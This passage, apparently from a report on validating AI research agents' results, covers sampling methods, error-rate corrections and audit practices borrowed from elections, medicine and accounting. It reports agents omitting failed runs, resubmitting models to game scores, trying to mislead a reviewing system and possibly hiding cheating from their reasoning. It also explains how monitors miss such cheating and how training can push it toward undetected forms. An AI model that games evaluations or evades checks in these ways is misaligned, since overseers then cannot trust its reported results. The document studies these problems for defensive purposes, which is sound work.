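The faults may also be invisible to the reader. If an agent left its failed runs out of the trace, the reader's sensitivity to that fault is zero, however many results are checked. Shared errors among research agents, a concern in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), make this worse, because a thousand results may all contain the same mistake.

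Finally, the sample has to be random across the whole batch. It is tempting to pick a few projects and read ten results from each, since the reader then has to learn fewer projects. But results from the same project tend to be good or bad together, so the tenth adds less than the first. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, recommends multiplying the sample size by the design effect,

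1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*,

where *b* is the number of results per project and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If *b* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, and the 427 readings become about 1,200.

### Estimating the true error rate

Validators often need to know how many results are faulty, rather than whether any are. Counting an imperfect checker's flags gives the wrong answer because the count leaves out missed faults and includes false alarms. A formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 corrects for both if the checker's sensitivity and false alarm rate are known.

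Let *θ* be the true share of faulty results, *s* the checker's sensitivity and *f* the share of sound results that it flags. The share of all results that it flags, *a*, is made up of faulty and sound ones:

*a* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction,

*θ* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Dong's AI auditor has a sensitivity of 72.8% and a false alarm rate of 36.0%, so if 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty, it flags about 397. Correcting for these error rates recovers the true rate of faulty programs, (0.397 − 0.360) / (0.728 − 0.360) ≈ 10%.

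However, this estimate is only so accurate because the two error rates are exactly right. If the false alarm rate were really 34%, the same 397 flags would mean that 15% of the programs are faulty, and if it were 38%, only 5%. The estimate is this sensitive because the denominator, *s* − *f*, is small, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes. The closer a checker is to flagging good and bad results equally often, the less its flags reveal about how many results are faulty.

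Uncertainty of this kind can leave a finding unsupported. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two experimental conditions. The correction reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

The uncorrected error count can be too high or too low. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a checker that passes 30% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones. This checker reports too many errors when fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong, because false alarms then outnumber misses, and too few when more than a quarter are wrong.

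When faults are rare, false alarms can account for every flag. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and it wrongly called 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs similar. If it calls fewer than 3.2% of all pairs similar, the estimate corrected for this error is negative, and the researchers set it to zero. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 traces, or 2.4%, so a false alarm rate of 2.4% could account for all of its flags. They had a second AI review confirm each flag, which should make false alarms rarer, but they do not report either error rate.

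The correction is useless if the checker never flags anything, because with *a* = 0 the formula gives zero or less whatever the true rate is. The coffee-ordering agent's automated quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge underlying the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, not to these notes. The relevant sensitivity is therefore that of the whole system, up to the point where somebody acts on a flag.

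### Correcting many machine scores with a few human readings

A more direct approach is to have a machine score every result and people read a random sample of them. Survey statisticians call this double sampling.

Suppose an AI checker scores 10,400 results and people read a random 400 of them. Among the 10,000 that nobody read, the checker flags 3,000, or 30%. The 400 human readings turn out like this:

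| | People find it faulty | People find it sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 100 | 28 | 128 |
| Checker does not flag it | 12 | 260 | 272 |

In the sample, the checker flags 32% of the results and people find 28% faulty, so the checker overstates the rate by 4 percentage points. It flags 30% of the large set, so the corrected estimate for that set is 30% − 4% = 26%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method and worked out its margin of error. Let *n* be the number of human readings and *N* the number of results with only a machine score. For each human reading, take the machine's verdict minus the person's, with 1 for faulty and 0 for sound. If *V* is the variance of these differences and *W* is the variance of the machine's verdicts, the 95% margin is

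1.96 × √(*V* / *n* + *W* / *N*).

In the example, the machine and the people disagree on 40 of 400 results, so *V* is 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984. *W* is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the margin is 3.2 percentage points. The 400 human readings alone would give an estimate of 28% with a margin of 4.4 points. Reducing that margin to 3.2 points without the machine scores would take about 755 human readings, around 350 more.

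To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed human labels for 189 galaxies when they also used a computer vision model, compared with 449 without it. The reduction was smaller in other tests, such as from 900 labels to 764 in a study of gene activity. When they treated the models' predictions as true, their confidence intervals were narrow but missed the right answer in every application.

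The saving depends on how often the checker and the human readers disagree. When faults are rare, even a good checker may raise more false alarms than there are faults, and its scores then add noise. A refinement gives the checker's scores a weight *λ*, where *λ* = 0 ignores them and *λ* = 1 gives the method above. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased even if the checker is biased, and a well-chosen weight makes the estimate at least as precise as the human readings alone.

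The Rogan-Gladen correction gives nearly the same answer here, 25.5%, but the two methods rely on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference in this form needs a random sample from the batch. Rogan-Gladen can use error rates measured elsewhere, such as on a set of planted faults, if those rates also hold for the batch. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it stays unbiased when faults are more common in one set than in the other. For research agents, the random sample seems safer because a checker's sensitivity varies a lot between kinds of faults, and planted faults may be easier to detect than real ones.

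Both methods assume the human verdict is correct. If people miss a third of the faults, the corrected estimate will be about a third too low, even if its margin of error is narrow.

### Which results to read

Having people read only the results that a monitor has flagged finds faults quickly but leaves the overall fault rate unknown. Even if all 39 flagged traces contain cheating, the total could be much higher, because the monitor may have missed other cases.

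| Share of cheating that the monitor catches | Total cases | Missed cases | Random readings of unflagged traces needed to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39 | 0 | – |
| 70% | 56 | 17 | 274 |
| 30% | 130 | 91 | 50 |
| 20% | 195 | 156 | 29 |

The last column assumes a reader who makes no mistakes and a 95% confidence level. Checking the 39 flagged traces, however thoroughly, would not distinguish between these rows. Reading 29 of the unflagged traces would take an afternoon or two and would probably expose a monitor that catches only one case in five. In its summary of the study, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning. Reading a few hundred randomly chosen traces would test this.

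Reading only surprising results has the same weakness and adds a bias. People look hard for bugs in results that contradict their expectations and accept results that don't, so the remaining errors mostly confirm what they already believed.

In a simple random sample, every result has the same chance of selection, so the fault rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate in the batch. The disadvantage is that most of the checking goes to sound results.

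Stratified sampling divides the batch into groups and draws a random sample from each. Stevenson notes that it is more precise when the results within a group are similar and the groups differ. Suppose half of 10,000 results come from routine coding tasks, where 2% are faulty, and half from open-ended research, where 30% are. The overall rate is 16%. If a perfect reader checks 400 results, a simple random sample estimates that rate to within 3.6 percentage points, 95% of the time. Taking 200 from each group reduces the margin to 3.3 points. Taking 94 routine results and 306 open-ended ones reduces it to 2.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the open-ended ones. The gain is modest, but stratifying also ensures that the reader checks some of each type of work.

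Risk-based selection concentrates on the results most likely to be faulty. Suppose a fifth of the unflagged traces came close to the monitor's threshold, and these are five times as likely to contain cheating as the rest. If 1% of all unflagged traces contain cheating, the rate is 2.8% among those near the threshold and 0.6% among the rest. A reader who catches 70% of cheating would need to read 153 near-threshold traces to be 95% sure of finding a case, compared with 427 traces chosen at random from all the unflagged ones.

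This saving depends entirely on guessing correctly where the cheating is. If the suspicious traces are no more likely than the others to contain cheating, 153 readings have only a 66% chance of finding a case. The guess may be hard to make, since the Arcadia Impact researchers found it difficult to predict which runs would involve cheating.

A sensible plan can devote most of the readings to flagged and suspicious results, but should always include a random sample of everything else. Only that sample can reveal an unexpected kind of fault or show whether the monitor still works. Someone other than the agent or its developer should draw the sample after the results are in, so that nobody can prepare the chosen results specially. To estimate the overall fault rate, the reader has to weight each group's rate by its share of the batch, because the raw rate among all the readings would be much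 too high.

### When checking deters cheating

So far, the agents' behaviour has not depended on whether anyone checks it. Economists who study inspections expect people to cheat less when they are more likely to get caught, and a simple calculation shows how likely that has to be to deter cheating.

Let *g* be what a cheat gains if nobody notices and *L* what they lose if somebody does, both compared with honest work. If *q* is the chance of detection, cheating brings (1 − *q*)*g* − *qL* on average. This is zero or less when

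*q* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection (*q*) is enough to deter cheating. *q* is the share of results that someone reads multiplied by the reader's sensitivity, so a reader with a sensitivity of 0.7 has to read one result in seven. If the loss only equals the gain, *q* has to be 50%, and the same reader has to read 71% of the results. A reader with a sensitivity of 0.3 could not deter cheating in that case even by reading every result, because *q* would be only 30%.

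False alarms make deterrence harder because honest work also carries a risk of punishment. If honest workers lose *L* with probability *h*, the condition becomes *q* ≥ (*g* + *hL*) / (*g* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain and *h* = 5%, the required chance of detection rises from 10% to 14.5%.

The condition clearly applies to a company that submits agents' results to a regulator or a customer, because the company can lose money and reputation. Whether it applies to the agent itself is less clear. The agent has to know about the checks, or have learned from them, and its choices have to respond to what it stands to gain or lose. Many agents start each session afresh and lose nothing when a bad result is deleted. For them *L* = 0, so the condition is met only if detection is certain.

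Some agents do reason about payoffs. Of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues report, 26 consisted of submitting the same model again in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery" and concluded that it was rational to keep trying. An agent lost almost nothing if a resubmission failed to score higher. The organisers could remove the gain by scoring each model on the average of its runs instead of the best one, which would suit this case better than more inspection.

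Developers can impose this loss through training, by rewarding an agent for results that pass a check and penalising it for results that fail. Training will then tend to make cheating rarer wherever it scores worse on average than honest work. But this applies to each kind of cheating separately, and the checker catches some kinds more reliably than others.

Suppose *L* is four times *g*, so the detection chance has to be at least 20%. The agent cheats by hard-coding answers and by leaving out unfavourable runs, equally often. The checker catches hard-coding 60% of the time and missing runs 5% of the time. Training discourages hard-coding, which loses 2*g* per attempt on average, but encourages leaving out runs, which gains 0.75*g*. This happens even though the average detection rate, 32.5%, is above 20%.

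The change would not be visible in the statistics. Suppose there were 200 attempts before training, 100 of each kind, and the checker flagged 65, a sensitivity of 32.5%. Afterwards there are 150 attempts, all of them omissions, and it flags about 8. Anyone who still assumes the old sensitivity will conclude that there were about 25 attempts, and will overestimate how much training reduced the number.

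How strongly real agents would respond in this way depends on the training method and on whether they ever happen to find the kind of cheating that goes undetected. Some agents already try to evade checks without such training. In 8 of the 39 attempts, the agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. Anthropic also warns that future models may stop revealing their cheating in their reasoning.

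Developers who train on the outcomes of checks should therefore measure the checker's sensitivity again afterwards, by having people read a new random sample of results. They should also keep at least one kind of check out of both training and model selection. If a developer tries twenty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the fewest flags, that version may just be the best at hiding its cheating.

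## How other fields check automated analysis

Election officials, hospital laboratories and accountants rely on machines or routines that produce far more results than anyone could check by hand, so they had to decide what to check long before research agents existed. Their methods differ in who picks the sample and what the checkers compare it with, and some have caught much less than people assumed.

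### Elections

In most US elections, voters mark or print paper ballots and scanners count them. In a risk-limiting audit, people then compare a random sample of ballots with the machine count. They continue until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result. Texas held its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026, and 16 other states run similar ones, according to Texas Border Business' *Texas Secretary of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote* (2026).

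The number of ballots to check depends on how close the race was. Suppose the machines report a lead of 2,000 votes on 100,000 ballots, a margin of 2%. If the reported winner did not win, the machines' errors must have added at least 2,000 votes to the lead. One misread ballot can add at most two, when the machine records a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner, so the machines must have misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1%. A 95% chance of finding at least one of these requires checking 299 random ballots, the same as the number of traces needed when 1% of them contain cheating.

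Real audits use a slightly larger number. In the simple version, a single ballot that overstates the lead by two votes would force a full hand count, even if an auditor had just pulled the wrong sheet out of the box. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-limiting Audits*, by Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark, is the standard guide to the calculation. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes that builds on it, adds a safety factor *γ* = 1.03905. If *μ* is the margin as a share of all ballots and *α* is the risk limit, the audit can stop when

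(1 − *μ*/2*γ*)ⁿ × (1 − 1/2*γ*)⁻ᵃ × (1 − 1/*γ*)⁻ᵇ ≤ *α*.

Here *n* is the number of ballots in the sample, *a* is the number of them that overstated the lead by one vote, and *b* is the number that overstated it by two. Errors in the other direction allow the audit to stop a little sooner, and this version leaves them out. With no discrepancies, a risk limit of 5% and a margin of 2%,

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.02/2.0781) ≈ 309.8,

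so the auditors need 310 ballots.

| Discrepancies in the sample | Ballots needed at a 2% margin | At a 1% margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | 622 |
| One ballot overstated the lead by one vote | 378 | 758 |
| One ballot overstated the lead by two votes | 650 | 1,302 |

The total number of ballots does not appear in the formula, so a state needs hardly more than a city with the same margin.

This method requires a machine record of each ballot. Without one, auditors can only estimate the winner's share from the paper ballots. In a two-candidate race with a 2% margin, they have to distinguish 51% from 50%, and an ordinary significance test needs about 6,800 ballots to have even a 50% chance of doing so.

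The calculation also assumes that nobody can predict the sample or change the records afterwards. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires each county to upload its ballot records ten days after the election, together with a hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. Three days after that, members of the public roll a ten-sided die to produce a number of at least 20 digits, which a program uses to select the ballots. The main parties nominate the auditors, who normally cannot work for the county clerk. The auditors check the seals on the storage boxes and record what they see on each ballot. If the result does not satisfy the risk limit, the state draws more ballots, up to a full hand count.

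In July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in Boulder County audited 289 of about 100,400 primary election ballots and found no discrepancies, as Boulder County's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) reports. The Republican member of the board that certifies the results still refused to sign, mainly because of disagreements over statewide election policy.

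Colorado has run risk-limiting election audits since 2017. None had found a discrepancy caused by the voting system failing to work as intended, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2024). That finding does not rule out what the department's *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* calls a "voting system limitation", where the machine counts a choice that the voter had tried to correct. The department's own staff decide the most likely cause of each discrepancy, so these judgments do not come from an outside checker.

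Auditors make mistakes too. In Colorado, they sometimes fetched the wrong ballot or entered the wrong choice. In Wyoming, where the law required a hand count of 5% of ballots in 2026, auditors in Campbell County found ten discrepancies and traced all ten to their own counting, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). Auditors should therefore recheck a discrepancy before attributing it to the machine.

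Auditing a fixed share of ballots, as Wyoming does, is easy to explain and cheap, at roughly $70 to $500 in the counties that gave figures. But it checks too few ballots in small races and too many in large ones. In a local race with 400 ballots and a margin of eight votes, four misread ballots could produce a tie, and a 5% sample of 20 ballots has only a 19% chance of including any of the four. In a race with a million ballots, a 5% sample is 50,000 ballots, far more than the 310 that a 2% margin requires. Pennsylvania's counties recount 2% of ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer, alongside a risk-limiting audit, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026).

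Election auditors can save a lot of work if they know which ballots contain the race they are checking. In *More style, less work*, Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2020) consider an election with 10,000 ballots and two races, each with a margin of 10%. One race is on every ballot and needs a sample of 64. The other is on only a tenth of the ballots. If the auditors draw from all 10,000, they need 721 ballots, because most of them don't include the second race. With a list of which ballots include it, about 122 are enough for both races.

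These checks do not help if the paper records are wrong. Georgia's 2020 presidential race had a margin of 0.3%, so the state's audit became a full hand count of about five million ballots. VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) concludes that the count confirmed Joe Biden's victory, with a total that differed from the machines' by 0.11%. In *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, Stark (2024), who wrote the first paper on risk-limiting audits, found no evidence that the outcome was wrong, but argues that the audit could not show that it was right.

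Stark objects that Fulton County's reported audit totals left out at least 11 batch tallies with over 3,900 votes, although including them would have added 706 votes to Biden's lead. The more basic objection is that Georgia had in-person voters use devices that print the ballot, and few voters check the printout. If a device printed the wrong name, even a perfect hand count would include the error.

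### Cervical smears

In cervical screening, a cytotechnologist examines a slide for abnormal cells. An abnormal result normally leads to further examination, so a false alarm can be corrected. A slide with a missed abnormality is filed as negative, and nobody may look at it again. US federal rules therefore require laboratories to have a supervisor or another qualified person review at least 10% of the cases that their staff read as negative.

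Some of these cases are chosen at random, and others come from patients at higher risk. New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed a standard with the same combination. The minimum sample stays at 10% whatever the reviewers find, whereas in an election audit each error that favours the reported winner makes the sample larger.

The second reading fails to catch most of the slides missed in the first. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that reviewers caught only 30% of the missed slides when atypical cells of any grade counted as abnormal, and none when only more serious abnormalities counted. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 abnormal slides and its staff miss 200 of them. A 10% sample of the negatives would include about 20 of the missed slides. At the 30% rate, reviewers would catch about six of those, so the rule would correct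 3% of the misses.

It also leads the laboratory to overestimate its sensitivity. The laboratory would extrapolate from six misses in a tenth of the negatives to 60 in all of them, and so estimate that its staff catch 800 of 860 abnormal slides, or 93%. The true figure is 80%. If the reviewers had noticed only two misses, the estimate would be 98%. Most US laboratories do report sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies have found about 80%.

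Laboratories in Wales rechecked every negative slide for about a minute each. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, experts recommended this over rechecking a 10% sample at normal speed because studies had found it at least as good at preventing misses. If a normal-speed check has a sensitivity of 30%, checking a 10% sample catches only 3% of all misses, so a quick look at every slide needs to catch just 3% to match it. At least two Welsh laboratories also mixed in slides known to be abnormal to test the reviewers.

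In Canada and the United Kingdom, some laboratories have a second person look quickly at the slides before the full reading. This order lets the laboratory measure what share of abnormal slides the quick look catches. Suppose the quick look flags 320 of the 800 abnormal slides that the full reading later finds, or 40%, and another 80 that the full reading misses. If it catches the same share of the slides that the full reading misses, those 80 are 40% of all the misses, so the full reading missed 200. Like other estimates from two readers, this one is too low if some slides are hard for both.

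Computers now scan the slide first, and the cytotechnologist then examines a smaller area of it under the microscope. US rules limit staff to 100 slides in an eight-hour day, but laboratories generally accept higher numbers for slides that a computer has already screened, according to *Informatics applied to cytology*. A second reviewer who examines only the areas the computer selected cannot find a cell it missed elsewhere, so the review should include the rest of the slide.

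*Cancer of the Uterine Cervix*, an older review, cites an average sensitivity of 51% for a single smear in detecting serious abnormalities or cancer. One reason for missed cases is that the doctor's brush may not pick up the abnormal cells, and even a perfect reviewer can't find cells that aren't on the slide. Rerunning an agent's code on the agent's data is similarly limited because it can't recover evidence that the data doesn't contain.

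Later events can reveal what all the readings missed. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes a Polish audit of about three million smears taken between 2010 and 2013, which used later diagnoses of invasive cancer to identify 613 apparently missed cases. The auditors mixed the slides with randomly selected ones so that the experts reviewing them would not know which patients had developed cancer. But the laboratories refused or were unable to hand over some of the slides, and only 431 of the 613 reached the experts. This kind of audit works better if someone other than the laboratory keeps the evidence.

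### Gene sequencing

Genetics laboratories have traditionally checked positive results, unlike cytology laboratories, which mostly check negative ones. A modern sequencer reads a patient's DNA in millions of short pieces. Software assembles the pieces and lists variants, the places where the patient's DNA differs from a reference. According to *Sanger validation of WGS variants*, guidelines from the American College of Medical Genetics at first required laboratories to confirm every variant by a second method before reporting it. Laboratories usually chose Sanger sequencing, an older technique that reads one selected stretch of DNA at a time.

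The two methods agreed so often that many laboratories began to doubt whether confirmation was worth the delay. *Sanger sequencing is no longer always necessary based on a single-center validation* (Arteche-López, Ávila-Fernández and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,109 variants from 825 clinical samples and found no disagreements. If these variants are typical of the laboratory's work, its rate of false variants is below 0.27% with 95% confidence. Other studies found 91% to 99% agreement overall, and up to 100% for high-quality variants.

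Laboratories could therefore limit confirmation to doubtful variants, if they could recognise them. One recent definition of a high-quality variant requires a quality score of at least 100 from the software and at least 20 readings of that position, with at least a fifth of them showing the variant. Such thresholds need testing, because a plausible sign of quality can be useless. In *Comprehensive Analysis to Improve the Validation Rate for Single Nucleotide Variants*, Park, Rhee and colleagues (2014) checked 348 variants and found that those with higher quality scores were more likely to be real, but that the number of readings made no difference.

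According to *How to Read a Next-Generation Sequencing Report for AML and MDS*, a guide for doctors who treat blood cancers, current US professional guidelines recommend confirming a result when it is ambiguous or close to the detection limit, when its meaning is unclear, or when it would immediately affect treatment. The decision therefore depends on how harmful an error would be as well as how likely it is. Confirmation is often unnecessary for common mutations that a laboratory's test has been shown to detect reliably.

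Some laboratories still confirm everything they can. *MCPH1 and DNA Damage Response Pathway Genes as Candidate Susceptibility Loci*, a 2026 breast cancer study, checked 20 variants with Sanger sequencing and confirmed all 20. The study also found a copy-number variant (a missing or repeated part of a gene), but reported it as provisional because Sanger sequencing cannot detect this kind of change.

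High agreement in routine tests does not guarantee high agreement in research. *Whole-exome sequencing of BRCA-negative breast cancer patients and case–control analyses identify variants* searched for variants linked to breast cancer and obtained 14. Four were in DNA too repetitive or variable for Sanger confirmation. Of the other ten, three were probably false. Such a search can favour errors, because a sequencing error that happens to occur mainly in the patients' data looks exactly like a link to the disease. AI agents that search many experiments for a striking result have the same problem.

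The second method can also be wrong. Sanger sequencing starts by making many copies of a stretch of DNA. Everyone has two versions of most genes, and if the copying fails for one of them, any variant on that version disappears from the result. De Cario, Kura and colleagues (2020), in *Sanger Validation of High-Throughput Sequencing in Genetic Diagnosis*, discuss this failure, known as allelic drop-out, in a study of 218 patients that found three cases where the two methods disagreed. A laboratory that automatically accepted the Sanger result in such cases could discard a real variant.

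Confirmation also cannot detect variants that the software failed to list. The 1,109 matches show that the laboratory's positive results were reliable, but a sequencer that missed half of all variants could have produced the same record.

### Clinical trials

During a clinical trial, hospital staff copy information from patients' medical records into the trial's database. In source data verification, monitors working for the trial's sponsor visit the hospitals and compare the database with the original records. When they find a difference, they send the hospital a query, and its staff correct the entry. Many sponsors used to have monitors check every entry.

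The ICON6 cancer trial shows how much work this takes. Its organisers wanted to use the results in an application to sell the drug, so a contractor verified the data after the fact. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that the verification took 594 days of visits to 63 sites, covered 486 patients and raised 3,253 queries. The contractor did not give the organisers a summary of how many entries had changed. In their own quality control, the organisers found errors in 0.47% of the 7,686 most important entries they checked and in 0.18% of 59,261 others. Of the 36 errors in the important entries, 30 concerned reports of serious adverse events.

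Such low error rates rarely alter a trial's conclusion if the errors are random. Suppose 60% of patients improve on a new drug and 50% on the old one. If hospitals record 2% of outcomes the wrong way round in both groups, the database will show 59.6% and 50%, and the drug's advantage shrinks from 10 points to 9.6. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* argues more generally that random errors hardly bias a large randomised trial. Errors that favour one group are far more harmful. If staff record a tenth of the failures as successes, but only for the new drug, its success rate rises to 64% and its advantage to 14 points.

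Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, analysed the same trial twice, using the data from before and after full verification. The comparison between treatments came out much the same both times. This was only one trial, and a fraudulent or careless hospital could have produced a different result, but the finding made the cost of full verification harder to justify.

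In risk-based monitoring, sponsors concentrate on the data that matter most. *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain*, the 2026 protocol of a trial with low risk to patients, is typical. Monitors will verify all entries about consent, eligibility, random assignment, the main outcomes and adverse events, but only 20% of other entries. A data manager will watch the incoming data remotely, and sites that fall below a set standard will get extra visits. The sponsors in *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* similarly rated data as high, medium or low risk by how much harm an error could do.

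Two European projects, ADAMON and OPTIMON, compared lighter monitoring with the traditional kind. ADAMON randomly assigned trial sites to one or the other and found that the lighter version was no worse by the standard it had set in advance. But some monitors interviewed for *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* worried that they would miss systematic errors if they made fewer visits. The paper recommends additional checks on the combined data from all sites. For example, a statistician can notice that one hospital's blood pressure readings all end in zero. A monitor comparing individual entries with the hospital's records would not consider this an error.

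It also matters who chooses which patients' records are checked. During the I-SPY COVID trial, the pandemic prevented monitors from visiting hospitals. A US government funder later asked for retrospective verification, and at first the hospitals chose which patients' records the monitors would check, according to *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*. A low error rate in a sample chosen this way is weak evidence of the error rate among the other patients.

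The current international guideline for clinical trials, ICH E6(R3), dates from January 2025 and supports the risk-based approach. Under it, sponsors should identify the factors critical to a trial's quality while designing it, and match their monitoring to the risks. Sponsors can still do full verification, but they now need a reason for it.

### Financial audits

A company's accounting software records every sale and payment, and an outside auditor checks whether the resulting financial statements are free of errors large enough to mislead an investor. Auditors examine the largest and riskiest items individually and sample the rest.

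In one common method, auditors select dollars instead of invoices. Suppose customers owe a company $10 million according to its books, and an error of $300,000 would be material. If invoices for sales that never took place account for that much, 3% of the dollars are false. The auditor picks dollars at random and examines the invoice that each belongs to. The chance that 99 dollars all lead to genuine invoices is 0.97⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An invoice for $50,000 is 50 times as likely to be picked as one for $1,000, so the auditor is more likely to examine the invoices that could contain the largest errors.

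An auditor who samples from the dollars recorded in a company's books will never select a bill that the company owes but left out. To find such omissions, auditors start from other records. For instance, they look at payments the company made after the end of the year and check whether it had recorded the debts. Similarly, a checker who samples only the experiments in an agent's report will miss any that the agent left out, so the checker needs some other list of what the agent ran.

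If auditors find errors in a sample, they estimate the total error in all the accounts and ask the company to correct it. If the company refuses and the error is material, the auditors have to say so in the published opinion.

Companies pay for their own audits, so auditors lack the financial independence that NASA's definition requires. US rules require a committee of a listed company's board, rather than the managers who prepared the accounts, to hire the auditor. The auditor may not own shares in the company or keep its books, and the partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years. These rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, because an auditor who is too strict can still lose the client.

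Software now lets auditors test every transaction. A program can compare all of a company's 200,000 sales with its orders, deliveries and payments, and list perhaps 1,500 that do not match. This removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but somebody still has to find out why the 1,500 do not match. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, amended its standards in June 2024 to address what it calls technology-assisted analysis. Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, warned in *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities* that auditors who do not properly investigate the items their software identifies may miss errors in the accounts. Williams also saw a risk that some auditors were avoiding such software because they were unsure whether the old standards allowed it.

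The amendments also cover data that come from a third party but reach the auditor through the company, such as an electronic bank statement that the company could have altered. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, asked the regulator to postpone the relevant paragraph, arguing that it was too unclear to apply (*Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date*, 2025). The regulator issued a policy statement on the paragraph later that year. According to the PCAOB, the amendments apply to fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2025. For a company that uses the calendar year, the first audit under them is that of its 2026 accounts, which is not finished yet, so there is hardly any evidence so far on whether the amendments improve audits.

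### What each practice needs

Each of these checks relies on something that the process being checked did not produce or cannot change. Some, but not all, of the results that research agents produce can be checked this way.

| Practice | What it needs | AI-run experiments that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot comparison | The original items, and the machine's verdict on each | Tests that save every answer and every grade |
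| Rescreening of negatives | Preserved slides, and reviewers whose sensitivity is known | Projects with complete traces, if someone has tested the reviewers |
| Confirmation of variants | A second method with different errors, and a reliable sign of doubt | Designs for molecules or materials that a laboratory can make and measure |
| Source data verification | Original records made by somebody else | Analyses of existing datasets |
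| Financial audit | Documents from third parties, and an auditor who does not answer to the managers | Experiments on rented computers, if an outsider can see the bills |

Ballot comparison fits a common type of machine-learning result almost exactly. Suppose an agent reports that its new prompt answers 5,200 of 10,000 questions correctly and the old one 5,000, with a language model as the grader. The prompts are like two candidates separated by a margin of 2%. On any one question, the grader can overstate the new prompt's lead by at most two, by wrongly marking the new prompt's answer correct and the old prompt's answer incorrect. Because this error is limited, people can check the lead by regrading both answers to 310 random questions. They confirm the lead if they find no errors, and the chance of that happening when there is no lead is at most 5%.

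The audit stays small only if the grader is very accurate. If 1% of the questions overstate the lead by one and none understate it, the expected number of questions that people must regrade rises to 964. Above about 1.5%, people will normally end up regrading everything. The language-model judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were wrong 8% of the time, though on a different task. Errors in the old prompt's favour would reduce the work, but a lead of two points may often be too small to confirm this way.

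The saved answers also have to be the ones the models gave. A laboratory can follow Colorado's example by having its own system store and hash the answers during the run, then drawing the sample afterwards. These steps would not catch a fault that arises before the record is made, as in Georgia. If the agent had already seen the questions, or tried fifty prompts and reported only the best, people could regrade all 10,000 answers and find nothing wrong.

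Genetics laboratories were able to stop confirming every variant because they had first confirmed thousands and learned which ones to doubt. Few laboratories have a comparable record for research agents, and they would have to update that record often. A sequencer may stay in use for years, but developers replace the model behind an agent every few months, and the new model may make different mistakes. An agent's stated confidence could serve as a quality score only if someone had shown that it predicts errors.

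The case for lighter monitoring of clinical trials applies even less well to AI agents. Lighter monitoring works because random errors affect both groups alike, but an agent that keeps whatever scores highest will collect errors in its own favour. Also, when an agent generates its own data, as in a simulation, nobody can check the data against a source unless the computer system keeps a log that the agent cannot edit.

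Financial auditors check records against outside documents, and this may be the easiest practice to copy. Suppose an agent reports 12 training runs of 20 GPU-hours each, 240 in total, but the company that rents out the processors has billed for 3,000. Debugging and failed starts might account for the difference, or the agent might have done many more runs and reported only the best results. The checker can't tell which from the bill, but now knows to ask about the other 2,760 hours, even if the agent's own records omit them.

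## Building validation into the experiment

A log of every training run would have accounted for those 2,760 hours, but somebody has to switch the log on before the agent starts. Much of what a checker needs must also be set up in advance. Test data are useful only if the agent never had access to them, and once the results are in, nobody can tell which of fifty analyses the agent had planned unless the plan was recorded beforehand. Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme show how much validation depends on this preparation.

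### Nine agents and one score

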